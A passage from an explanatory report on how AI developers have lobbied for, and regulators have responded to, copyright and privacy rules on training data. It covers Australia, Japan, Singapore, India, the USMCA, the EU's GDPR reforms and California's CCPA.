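Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". The table compares the plan with Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive, a text and data mining exception that lets rightsholders opt out, to test her description.

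| | EU Article 4 | First Australian model | Second Australian model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer needs first | Lawful access to the work | Paid deals with enough rights holders | A paid licence from a body for that industry |
| Creators outside the deals | Developer may use their work without paying | Developer may use their work; they might get money from a fund | The licence covers their work |
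| How to refuse | Machine-readable opt-out | Digital protection | Digital protection |

Cash's charge is largely fair when applied to the first model. A novelist with no deal would be in almost the same position as a novelist in France, because the developer could use her books unless she had blocked it. She would also lose bargaining power once the developer reached the threshold, since it would no longer need her agreement. Unlike in Europe, though, some large rights holders would certainly be paid.

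The criticism is much less convincing against the second model. If the music society refused the developer's offer, the developer would have no licence, and training on the music would remain unlawful. Non-members would lose the right to be asked, but the society would negotiate for them and would have an interest in a good price.

Neither model fits Albanese's promise, because an artist who does nothing would not set the price under either one. The paper lists "control" and "compensation" among its principles, and the government can argue that an artist who opts out keeps control. But opting out may be difficult, as it is for photographers in Europe. The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

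### What the investment offer is worth

In the same week, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, met Australian officials and reportedly told *The Australian* that the company "isn't ready" to discuss training models locally if talks "can't get through the gating problem of the copyright barriers". Dean Ormston, who heads APRA AMCOS, accused the AI companies of using their size to pressure one government after another. He said he wanted training to happen in Australia under licence, and invited the companies to say what they needed and negotiate a price. In its submission to a parliamentary inquiry, APRA AMCOS said that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years.

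That may be because developers can train in the United States and argue fair use there. That option gives them less reason to buy an Australian licence and makes it believable that they would keep training elsewhere.

The threat applies to only some of the investment. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to be the first major customer of a planned Australian data centre. Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal in September 2026, before any change in the law. It will reportedly lease part of a proposed $32 billion site in Queensland, which still needed the local council's approval, and is expected to run Claude there but not train it unless the law changes. Australia evidently doesn't need to change its copyright law to attract data centres that serve customers. The government would be changing the law to win the additional investment in training, and the Treasury's note, as reported, does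 not separate that amount from the US$15 billion total.

The bargain would also be easier for companies to back out of than for creators. A company can postpone or shrink a data centre if its finances change, while creators would need a new act of parliament to get their old rights back. A government that wanted to make this bargain could require construction before the new rules took effect, or make the rules expire if the data centres were not built.

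### Letters and an inquiry

Rights holders abroad joined the campaign. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and more than 60 other signatories wrote to Albanese on 19 October that the proposals were an exception "in all but name" and broke several treaties. Only two are identifiably Australian organisations. Most of the others were presumably worried about the precedent, and the signatories warned that Australia could become a place to "launder infringement worldwide". They also said that Australia would be out of step with the United States, a claim that overlooks the two American rulings that training on books was fair use.

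The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members include film, music and publishing groups, argued in its own letter on 2 November that a fund reserved for Australians would breach the country's trade agreement with the United States, which requires equal treatment for American rights holders. Including Americans could make a fund much more expensive, or leave less for each Australian creator. The coalition also noted that the Productivity Commission, which had first suggested the exception, now recommended waiting three years before creating one.

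The broader treaty argument is less certain. Nordic countries have used extended collective licensing for decades, though not for AI training, while belonging to the main copyright treaty. The first model looks more vulnerable because it would allow the use of works whose owners had not agreed and might not have been paid.

A week after the second letter, the record labels' association published a poll of 1,524 adults. Laguilles (2026) reported in *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* that 78% wanted to keep the rule that developers need permission and 9% wanted to change it. The margin is too wide to be explained by the sponsor's influence alone. But the reported question was about removing the permission requirement, and people might have answered differently if it had mentioned payment.

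Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August. The opposition Coalition proposed it and the government agreed (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). The committee made more than 40 recommendations in its report on 24 November. In Recommendation 31, it asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies training large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators’ work*). In related recommendations, it calls for disclosure of training data.

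Both sides could find something they liked in the committee's report. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) presented it as help for the government, and said the music industry still opposed any change. APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* welcomed a finding that creators must keep control of their work. The committee did not say how payments would work, which is what the two sides disagree about. If its recommendation covers only training inside Australia, creators would get nothing from models that developers have already trained abroad.

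The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027. Developers may also face a court case, as Shine Lawyers announced on 20 November that it was investigating a class action against companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Bansal notes that the claimants would argue that developers needed consent, whereas a payment scheme would allow training as long as developers paid. The claimants would probably also have to show that some of the copying happened in Australia, which may be difficult. Getty dropped its training claim in London because of the same kind of problem.

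## Which other countries allow training without permission, and who pressed for it?

Japan and Singapore let companies train AI on copyrighted work without asking or paying, under laws passed before ChatGPT appeared. In India, a government committee proposed in December 2025 letting developers train without permission if they pay royalties. American technology associations want to add a protection for training to the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico.

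### Japan

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act depends more on the purpose of a use than on the amount copied. It permits people to use a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if they don't aim to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example, such as measuring how often certain words in a novel occur together rather than reading it for its story. The exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner".

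The exception covers commercial use and lets developers share their datasets with others. It doesn't require lawful access, according to the legal guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* from Chambers. But a developer that knowingly collects pirated copies is more likely to be held responsible if its model later produces infringing output.

Japan has had a narrower exception for data analysis since a 2009 amendment. *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, by the legal scholar Tatsuhiro Ueno, calls it the world's first. By 2015 the electronics industry wanted a more flexible exception. Sakakibara (2015) argued for one on behalf of the industry's association, JEITA, in *著作権分科会に提出した活用ビジネス12の具体例と柔軟性のある規定の提案*. The presentation listed services that copyright law might obstruct, including cloud storage, plagiarism checks and the analysis of online opinion. It also blamed the law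 for Japan's defeat in web search, since legalising search engines had taken 15 years and Japanese companies had given up by then. Consumer groups, the bar federation and a coalition of internet companies also wanted a flexible exception.

In July 2015, the Japanese government asked the public which useful activities the law was blocking and received 112 requests, according to Akiyama (2019), a former copyright official, in *平成30年改正の概要と立法過程*. Maeda (2019) writes in *柔軟な権利制限規定について* that information analysis was among the few the government prioritized.

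Officials also studied whether Japan should adopt American-style fair use. About 80% of the listed companies they surveyed would start a new business only if it was certainly or almost certainly legal, so a rule that left legality for judges to decide would have helped few of them. The government's advisory council also examined the story about search engines and did not find good grounds for blaming copyright law. Developers now make a similar claim, that strict copyright drives AI training abroad, and few governments have tested it as carefully.

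The Japanese government rejected fair use and proposed several narrower exceptions, including Article 30-4. Book publishers had doubted that Japan needed much change. The Japan Book Publishers Association opposed fair use in its *文化審議会著作権分科会法制・基本問題小委員会 中間まとめに対する意見* (2017), but conceded that some flexibility could help where a use did owners little harm. Akiyama said that rights holders' groups generally took the same position and did not fight the bill. Keidanren, the main business federation, told an upper-house committee in May 2018 that the bill was the best option.

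The campaign predates today's AI lobby, as OpenAI was founded more than six months after JEITA's presentation, but AI was already part of the discussion. Akiyama's examples included a new "Rembrandt" that a computer had painted after analyzing the originals, and an app that made pictures in the style of the animated film *Your Name*. Japan's officials therefore foresaw that people would use machines to imitate artists, though probably not how many would. The 2009 exception covered "statistical" analysis, and some people worried that this left out deep learning, the technique behind today's models.

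Rights holders became more worried in 2023, and the Japanese government responded with guidance instead of a new law. The draft guidance drew 24,938 public comments, 73 of them from organisations. The business association JANE (2024) praised the draft and urged the government to make the fullest use of Article 30-4.

Under the final guidance of March 2024, the exception does not apply if a developer also aims to let people enjoy the work. For example, a company needs permission to give a finished model extra training on one artist's drawings so that it will reproduce parts of them. If a model reproduces its training data "remarkably frequently", that may be evidence of such an aim, but it isn't proof, because the copying may be accidental.

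An earlier draft did not include the word "remarkably". Ueno, a professor on the committee, objected that without it companies might feel forced to prevent even frequent copying, and the committee added it. He had been promoting Japan as a "paradise for machine learning" since 2016. His account is unusually direct evidence that someone influenced a text, and it comes from a committee member rather than a company.

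The guidance also gives an example of unreasonable harm: copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Chambers reads the rule on robots.txt more narrowly than the UK government does. In its view, ignoring the file doesn't by itself take a developer outside the exception, but it may if the website's owner blocked crawlers in order to sell the site's content as a database for analysis.

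In August 2026 Japan's government added a voluntary code on generative AI. Companies that accept it should publish information about their training data and crawlers, or explain why they won't. Someone preparing a copyright lawsuit can also ask whether a company trained on their work. The code gives Japanese rights holders some of the disclosure that British campaigners failed to get by law, but developers can decline to accept it. The courts may do more for rights holders. Three newspaper groups sued the AI search company Perplexity in 2025, and Chambers expects the cases to clarify what counts as unreasonable harm.

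### Singapore

Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", commercial or not. The minister who presented the bill told Parliament that it would cover training an AI program, according to Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026). He said the government wanted the rule to support innovation and the country's AI and technology sectors. His explanation does not show which companies, if any, had asked for it.

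Singapore's exception is stricter than Japan's in two ways. The developer must have lawful access to the work, so it can't bypass a paywall. It may also share its copies only to verify results or for joint research, according to Reed Smith's *Text and data mining in Singapore*. This limit would make it hard to sell a dataset.

On contracts, however, Singapore favours developers. If a newspaper's subscription terms forbid data mining, the Act makes that restriction void. The newspaper can still decide who gets access and how much to charge, but it can't sell access for reading alone. Bird & Bird's *Coming Up in Singapore* considers this much more permissive than the EU's rule for companies. In *Singapore Inhibits Rightsholders Ability to Use Contracts*, Stephens objects that it undermines "the sanctity of contracts".

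The minister assured Parliament that computational analysis would not hurt copyright owners, because it treats works as data points and does not use their expression. The Academy points out that the Act does not limit the analysis in this way. The Act's own example is training a program to recognise images, which may well depend on how the artist drew them. The minister's assurance is even harder to apply to a model that writes stories, but a court might still find that the Act allows the training.

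According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, technology companies later also asked for permission to bypass digital locks for data analysis, but the government refused because this would undermine the requirement of lawful access and discourage licensing. The industry was divided, and SIIA (2024), a software and information trade association, also opposed the idea, while noting that its members might disagree about how copyright applies to generative AI. The regulations that list the permitted reasons for bypassing locks expire at the end of 2028, so companies will have another chance to ask.

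The Academy discussed the exception with developers and rights holders in August 2025 and did not reopen the basic policy. It recommended one change for developers, which would let companies send their copies to a contractor for analysis, and one for rights holders, which would deny the exception to a developer that got access by breaking a valid contract.

### India

In February 2024 the Indian government said that developers needed permission for commercial use of copyrighted works outside the existing exceptions, according to the critique *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*. In a working paper published on 8 December 2025, a committee set up by the industry department instead proposed that developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, whether or not the rights holder agreed, but would have to pay royalties, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory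 Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*.

A government-appointed body would set the rates, and courts could review them. A central organisation would collect and distribute the money. Creators would qualify for payment even if they didn't belong to a collecting society. The Hindu reported that developers would owe nothing until they commercialised a model, which would spare researchers and young companies an upfront bill.

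Nasscom, India's technology industry association, had one seat on the committee and dissented. It called forced royalties a "tax on innovation" and asked that developers be allowed to mine openly available content for free unless its owners opted out. The committee replied that small creators might not be able to enforce an opt-out, a strong objection that British creators had already raised. According to Sharma's *Nasscom pushes back against DPIIT plan* (2025), Nasscom and several large technology firms also said the scheme would be difficult or impossible to run. They may be right, since someone would have to decide how much of a model's revenue each of millions of owners should get. Storyboard18's *DPIIT releases working paper on copyright and AI* reported that the IT ministry nevertheless supported the plan.

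*Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency, notes that developers did not get the exception they wanted and creators lost the voluntary licensing they preferred. The table compares the proposal with the two laws already in force.

| | Japan | Singapore | India (proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial training | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
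| Lawful access | Not required | Required | Required |
| Opt-out | None | None, and contracts can't forbid analysis | None |
| Payment | None | None | Royalties once the model is commercialised |

The committee had promised a second paper within two months. It still had not prepared one by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

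The Delhi High Court has been more sympathetic to developers. In a case that the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI, it held that developing language models would become uneconomic if training required licences from many sources. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court also thought that an injunction would hurt Indian AI development and millions of users. Its licensing argument works better against individual licences than against the committee's plan, which would require only one. Hindustan Times' *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) stressed that the order is interim and warned developers not to read too much into it.

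### Brazil and Canada

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would give rights holders more than India's plan would. They could refuse to let developers use their work, and developers would have to pay for any work they used in commercial systems. The payment would depend partly on the developer's size and on how far its output competed with the originals. The bill then went to the lower house.

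In Canada, Google, Microsoft and the Toronto developer Cohere have asked for a text and data mining exception, and publishers have asked the government to refuse. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said in June 2025 that he supported payment for creators "in principle" but would not pre-empt the courts (Hemmadi, 2026, *U.S. tech groups want to use USMCA to end the AI copyright fight*).

### When exceptions pass easily

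Ueno lists the UK (2014), Germany, France, the EU, Switzerland and Singapore (2021) as having followed Japan. All of them acted before ChatGPT was released, when the obvious beneficiaries were researchers and search services, and few novelists or musicians could have named a machine that competed with them. A minister who told Parliament today that training makes no use of a work's expression would face much more opposition.

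But timing can't explain everything, because the British government announced its broad exception before ChatGPT's release and still had to withdraw it. Japan's officials had spent three years finding out what companies needed, and they gave up the fair use rule that rights holders feared most. The British government offered its creative industries no comparable concession. Since ChatGPT's release, India and Australia have both considered letting developers train without each owner's consent if they pay. These few cases suggest that an exception passes easily when rights holders expect to lose little from it, so developers now have to offer them something or get around their opposition.

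### The trade route

Technology companies and associations have tried to protect AI training through the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. In late 2025 the US Trade Representative, the government's trade negotiator, asked for views on the agreement ahead of a possible review. The technology association CCIA proposed a new annex on AI that would require each country's law to "support the ability of AI developers to train models without incurring copyright liability", Hemmadi reported. TechNet and a third association also wanted an annex with copyright exceptions. IBM asked the three countries to promise not to restrict training on commercial text that developers could lawfully access.

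Under such a clause, Canada's Parliament could still require developers to buy licences, but the United States could then bring a formal dispute and, if it won, withdraw trade benefits from Canadian exporters. Members of Parliament who wanted to help novelists would therefore have to consider the risk to other industries, such as car manufacturing. Rights holders have already gained from this kind of pressure. In 2022, Canada extended copyright from 50 to 70 years after an author's death because the USMCA required it.

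The clause would also affect the United States. American courts apply federal law even where it conflicts with the agreement, so the annex would not decide OpenAI's case in New York. But if the Supreme Court ruled that training was not fair use, the United States would be in breach of a clause it had asked its neighbours to accept. Developers could then tell Congress that it had to pass an exception.

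Canadian companies could also benefit. Cohere belongs to TechNet, a trade association that is asking the US government for much the same rule that Cohere has sought from the Canadian government.

The National Music Publishers' Association and the RIAA told the Trade Representative to keep the agreement's copyright provisions and reject exceptions for training. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, which also represents film studios and video game developers, wanted negotiators to leave the subject out. It said there was "no evidence" to support a broad exception. That is an overstatement, because the UK government found some evidence for such an exception, though not enough to persuade it to create one.

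In January 2026 a spokesperson for Canada's trade minister declined to say whether Ottawa would accept such a clause, and the US Trade Representative did not answer Hemmadi's questions. By May, CCIA was asking for binding provisions in trade agreements more generally. It named the UK, Australia and India as countries considering "more restrictive or uncertain approaches". It also wanted the US government to treat restrictive copyright rules as non-tariff barriers, meaning regulations other than tariffs that obstruct trade.

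The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States signed in 2016 and left a year later, is a precedent. But it only committed its members to "endeavour" to balance their copyright laws and let them decide how, whereas CCIA's annex would specify the result. If Washington adopted the association's broader approach, a British or Australian minister who wanted developers to buy licences would also have to worry about American tariffs.

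## How have developers sought looser European rules on personal data?

Developers want European law to confirm that they may train on people's data without asking first. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, after years of heavy lobbying and long before ChatGPT, so regulators have had to work out how it applies to training. In 2023 and 2024, regulators in Italy and Ireland got OpenAI, Meta and X to stop using some European data, at least for a while. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding provisions on AI to the GDPR. The EU's member states have since agreed on their own version, but the European Parliament has not settled its position, so the law has not changed.

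### Italy and Ireland step in

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, the Garante later found that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. To satisfy the Garante, it published a privacy notice for users and non-users and let everyone in Europe opt out of training, but the order did not end its training on Europeans' data.

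In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Some of the violations, such as weak age checks and a failure to report a data breach, had little to do with training. The Garante also told OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media explaining how people could object to the use of their data. OpenAI said that the fine was disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, and that it would appeal.

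In the spring of 2024 Meta told Europeans that from 26 June it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, citing "legitimate interests" as its legal basis. The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 countries. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because its European headquarters are in Dublin, asked Meta to wait. Meta paused on 14 June, calling this "a step backwards for European innovation". In August the same regulator took X to court over the training of its Grok model, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from Europeans that summer.

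In an open letter on 19 September 2024, Meta and several dozen other companies and researchers complained that data-protection authorities had created "huge uncertainty" about what data companies could train on. The signatories, who included the heads of Spotify, SAP and Ericsson, asked for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" that would let developers use European data.

Few of the signatories trained large general models, so the letter made Meta's dispute with a regulator look like a problem for European industry as a whole. It was partly a wider problem, because a Swedish company that builds on Meta's models, for example, benefits if they work well in Swedish. The signatories asked for decisions under existing law and did not ask the EU to amend the GDPR.

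### Opinion 28/2024

The Irish regulator had already asked the European Data Protection Board for a common answer. In Opinion 28/2024, published that December, the Board agreed that legitimate interests can be a valid legal basis for training, which was the point developers most needed. It left each national regulator to apply the three-part test for that basis.

The test is easier to pass for a social network than for a company that scrapes the web. Meta can notify its users, give them a form and wait before it starts training. A developer that scrapes newspapers can't do this for the people in the articles, so it has to rely more on filtering its data.

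The Board also had to decide when a model is anonymous. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so the owner of an anonymous model could run or publish it without any duties under the GDPR. Hamburg's regulator had argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data. The Board refused to adopt that as a general rule. It said a model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to get personal data out of it by any means they might reasonably use.

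The developer has to prove this. Regulators can ask for documentation of how it chose and cleaned its training data, and for the results of simulated attacks, such as testing whether a particular person's data was in the training set or trying to make the model reproduce that data. If the documentation is inadequate, a regulator may decide that the developer has broken its duty to show compliance.

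A regulator may fine a developer that trains a model unlawfully, make it erase part of its dataset or, in the worst case, order it to delete the model. A company that uses someone else's model should check whether a court or regulator has found that the developer trained it unlawfully. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone deploys it, the earlier breach does not make the later use unlawful. That gives developers a strong reason to invest in anonymisation, if they can make it work.

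### Meta starts again

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would resume AI training in Europe, using adults' public posts and comments and their conversations with its AI assistant, but not private messages. The Irish regulator noted that Meta had simplified its objection form, given people longer notice and added filters. It did not stop the plan, but asked Meta for a report on how well these measures worked.

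A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, then asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective way to pursue it with less data. In weighing that interest against users' rights, the court counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public, that Meta would strip out details such as full names and email addresses, and that users could object.

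Sensitive data raised a harder question for the court. A user who posts about her own illness has made it public herself, but her friends may post about it too. For sensitive data posted by others, the court compared Meta with a search engine and thought the ban would apply only once the person asked Meta to remove the data. This reading is generous to Meta, since someone without an account may never learn that Meta has data about them.

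The judges examined the case only briefly because it was an emergency application, and their ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. Even so, Meta could now in practice train on its European users' posts under the existing GDPR, after the dispute had delayed it by almost a year. The delay supports the companies' complaint that European decisions are slow, but the outcome weakens any claim that the GDPR makes training impossible.

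### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, on 19 November 2025. Three of its changes to the GDPR would affect training data.

The proposed Article 88c would let developers rely on legitimate interests for the "development and operation of an AI system", unless another law explicitly requires consent, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025). Developers already rely on this basis, but each has to write its own assessment without knowing whether regulators will accept it. Article 88c would still require them to balance their interests against people's rights, but it would establish that the basis is available for AI in principle.

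The Commission also wanted to give people an "unconditional right to object", a stricter rule than the existing one. At present, someone who objects has to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the developer can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

The second change concerns special-category data that remains in a dataset by accident. If the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on mixed data applies literally to training, a single diagnosis could bring a whole web crawl under the ban. The Commission proposed an exception for developers, who would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and delete any they found. If deletion took "disproportionate effort", they could leave the data in place but would have to keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

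For the woman whose multiple sclerosis was reported in a local newspaper, the developer would have to delete the article from its dataset once it noticed the diagnosis. If it noticed only after training, it would probably say that retraining was disproportionate and install a filter instead. This change is the most valuable of the three for developers because it would permit something that a strict reading of the law now forbids.

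The third change would narrow the definition of personal data. Even if somebody can identify the person a piece of information describes, that information would be "not necessarily personal data for every other person or entity". The change concerns pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and someone else holds the key.

Suppose an insurer sells a developer transcripts of customer calls, with codes instead of names. Under current law, the developer has to work out whether it could identify the customers by means it is reasonably likely to use. Under the Commission's definition, it would do much the same, but with a clear rule to rely on. If it could not identify them, the GDPR would not apply to its copy, so it would need no legal basis to use the data and the customers could not object. The change would make little difference to an ordinary web crawl, because news articles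 usually name people.

The table sets out the rules now, the Commission's proposal and the position that the Council of the EU adopted in October 2026.

| | Existing law | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis for training | Developer argues legitimate interests case by case | GDPR confirms that developers may use legitimate interests | Same confirmation |
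| Right to object | Person gives reasons; developer can sometimes refuse | Unconditional | As in existing law |
| Leftover sensitive data | Forbidden unless an existing exception applies | Delete it, or contain it if deletion takes disproportionate effort | Delete it, or contain it if deletion is technically impossible |
| Pseudonymised data | Depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify people | New definition excludes it for holders that cannot | Same definition as now, but a separate article excludes it for third parties that cannot |

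### How much came from the industry?

The clearest match between the Commission's proposal and an industry submission concerns the rules on cookies, which have little to do with training. In October 2025, CCIA Europe (2025), the European arm of the technology trade association, asked the Commission to "create a unified data framework" for the GDPR and the separate e-Privacy rules. A month later, the Commission proposed moving the rules on cookies into the GDPR.

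The proposal would let developers train on European data with less legal risk, which was also the aim of Meta's open letter. But Meta had asked for decisions, and the Board had since provided one. The Commission went further by proposing legislation. It also added a duty to delete sensitive data and an unconditional right to object, which developers had little reason to request. EAIF (2026) later treated Article 88c as a clarification, but an industry group's approval after publication does not show who first suggested the article.

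The Commission had other reasons too. In a 2024 report for the Commission, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's economic weakness. He later called for a radical simplification of the GDPR. The Commission had promised to "radically lighten the regulatory load" across the economy, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Big technology companies supported that agenda, as did many European businesses that don't train AI models.

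The Commission could cite a court ruling to support its change to the definition of personal data, as Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) explains. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that such data is not automatically personal for every recipient. The agency still had to treat it as personal, because it could link the codes to people. The ruling makes the change to the definition easier to explain without lobbying than either of the changes on AI.

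### The objections

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. They supported the aims of the changes on legitimate interests and leftover sensitive data but wanted better drafting, according to MediaLaws' *The EDPB and the EDPS issue a second joint opinion*. They also doubted that Article 88c was necessary, since Opinion 28/2024 had already confirmed the point, according to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*.

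The EDPB and EDPS opposed the new definition of personal data outright. In their press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), the Board's chair, Anu Talus, warned that it risked "significantly weakening individual data protection". The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it did not follow the Court's case law, although the Commission had presented it as doing so. The Court's ruling concerned one recipient in particular circumstances. Turning it into a general definition could encourage companies to decide for themselves that the GDPR does not apply to them, and people have no practical way to check. The authorities also objected to letting the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal, because the Commission could then change the reach of the law without Parliament.

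The digital rights network EDRi (2026) wrote that changes to the definition "should not be pursued under any circumstances". noyb has focused more on AI. In noyb's *AI* (2026), a response to the Council's version, Schrems calls the plan "a digital expropriation of Europeans" and says that companies could use decades of stored posts and chats with almost no limits. The group argues that the law would automatically treat AI companies' interests as overriding.

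That reading of the text goes too far, because the balancing test is part of legitimate interests and would still apply, as KIberblick points out. Two German lawyers, Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers, concluded that Article 88c essentially confirms existing law and gives companies little help, according to beck-live's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). But noyb could be right about the practical effect. A regulator that has to balance a company's interests against a user's may hesitate to rule against AI training once legislators have singled it out for approval. noyb is also right that the companies with the most stored data would gain most, and most of those are American.

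The Commission has answered critics by calling the package "a set of technical amendments", and a recital in the draft states that it will preserve "the same level of data protection". noyb complains that the Commission used this claim to justify a fast procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights. The Commission's position is awkward because it is hard to see why companies need Article 88c if it changes nothing, and legislators ought to know the size of any substantial change. The best defence is that the article would reduce developers' risk even if it only repeated the Board's opinion, because courts have to follow a statute but not the opinion.

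### The Council changes its mind

The member states dropped the new definition early. According to White, they had opposed it since February 2026, and the joint opinion supported them. They took much longer to decide on the AI rule. In a draft of 15 April they explicitly opposed adding Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Five weeks later, a new draft again suggested that AI systems could rely on legitimate interests, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026). In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) found that what remained of the main reforms had "largely migrated into recitals and EDPB guidance". By October the AI rule was back as a full article, numbered 88bis.

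The reasons for the reversal are not public. Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and noyb notes that most of the American and Chinese AI companies have their European headquarters there. But the May draft predates that, and other governments also wanted looser rules. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark kept asking for more changes. Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real people's data and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that a special article for AI would break with the GDPR's aim of applying equally to all technologies.

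Germany pushed hardest for deregulation. In late September it delayed a vote and proposed exempting some companies, non-profits and individuals from the GDPR entirely. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position when it was agreed on 21 October. noyb lists Germany as a supporter of the position, but KIberblick also reports that Germany voted against it, mainly over the protection of trade secrets, so Germany was evidently not seeking stricter privacy rules.

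The Council's text leaves the definition of personal data unchanged, but a new Article 25a would give companies that buy pseudonymised data much of what the Commission had offered them. A developer could treat the insurer's transcripts as non-personal if it could not identify the customers, but the transcripts would become personal data again if the developer passed them to someone who could. The GDPR would still apply to contractors that process data for someone else. The Council also replaced the Commission's unconditional right to object with a reference to the existing right, which is easier on developers. It is stricter than the Commission on leftover sensitive data, because a developer could not avoid deleting the data merely by showing that deletion would be expensive.

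### Parliament

The two members of the European Parliament who are preparing its position disagree about the purpose of the reform. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, doubts that weakening data protection can make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right EPP, wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Salla ran Meta's EU affairs office before her election, which is a good reason to examine her amendments closely. But her position is not simply Meta's, since Stroebele Romero reports that Salla would also like to use trade talks to make American companies pay for European data.

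Other members have proposed more than 1,500 amendments. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) grades members on their amendments to the privacy rules. On 19 November, a coalition of rights groups urged legislators not to sacrifice people's rights to simplification, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Businesses are lobbying too, and on 7 December the Swedish employers' federation announced seven amendments that it and its Nordic counterparts want.

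The same announcement, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, reports that talks in Parliament have paused because of a split within the EPP, Parliament's largest group. Parliament had planned to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can't begin until it does. The delay hurts Meta less than the one in 2024 did, because Meta can keep training on its users' posts. It could hurt developers that rely on scraped data more, because it is still unclear how the rules treat sensitive data in their crawls.

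## What has happened to privacy rules on training data outside Europe?

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the privacy laws that some states have passed usually exempt information that is already public. Developers therefore have less to ask for there than in Europe. They have mostly defended that exemption and tried to stop states from adding rules for AI. In 2025 California's privacy agency dropped most of its planned limits on training after a campaign by business groups. Elsewhere, Brazil's regulator made Meta stop training on users' posts for two months in 2024. Regulators in Japan and South Korea have proposed looser rules.

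### What California lets a developer collect

US federal privacy law covers particular kinds of data, such as hospitals' medical records and details that online services collect from young children. No federal statute gives people a general right to object when a developer downloads a page about them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, but a developer that scrapes a newspaper has usually made no promises to the people in the articles.

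The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is among the strictest state laws. It lets residents see, correct and delete personal information that businesses above a certain size hold about them. But it does not count "publicly available" information as personal information. A California State Assembly document lists three kinds of information that qualify as publicly available:

- Information that federal, state or local government records lawfully make available.
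- Information that a business reasonably believes the person, or "widely distributed media", lawfully made available to the general public.
- Information from someone the person told, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience.

The CCPA also exempts truthful, lawfully obtained information on matters of public concern, according to the official summary of California's *AB 1008* (2023). Biometric information, such as a faceprint, does not count as public if a business collects it without the person's knowledge, according to TrueVault, a privacy-compliance company.

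If the woman who objected to the planning application lived in California, an AI developer could collect her name, her street and her multiple sclerosis diagnosis from the newspaper article. The CCPA would give her no right to have them deleted, because a newspaper is widely distributed media. In Europe, the same diagnosis is special-category data. If a friend had posted about her illness instead, her right to deletion under the CCPA would depend on whether she had limited who could know about it.

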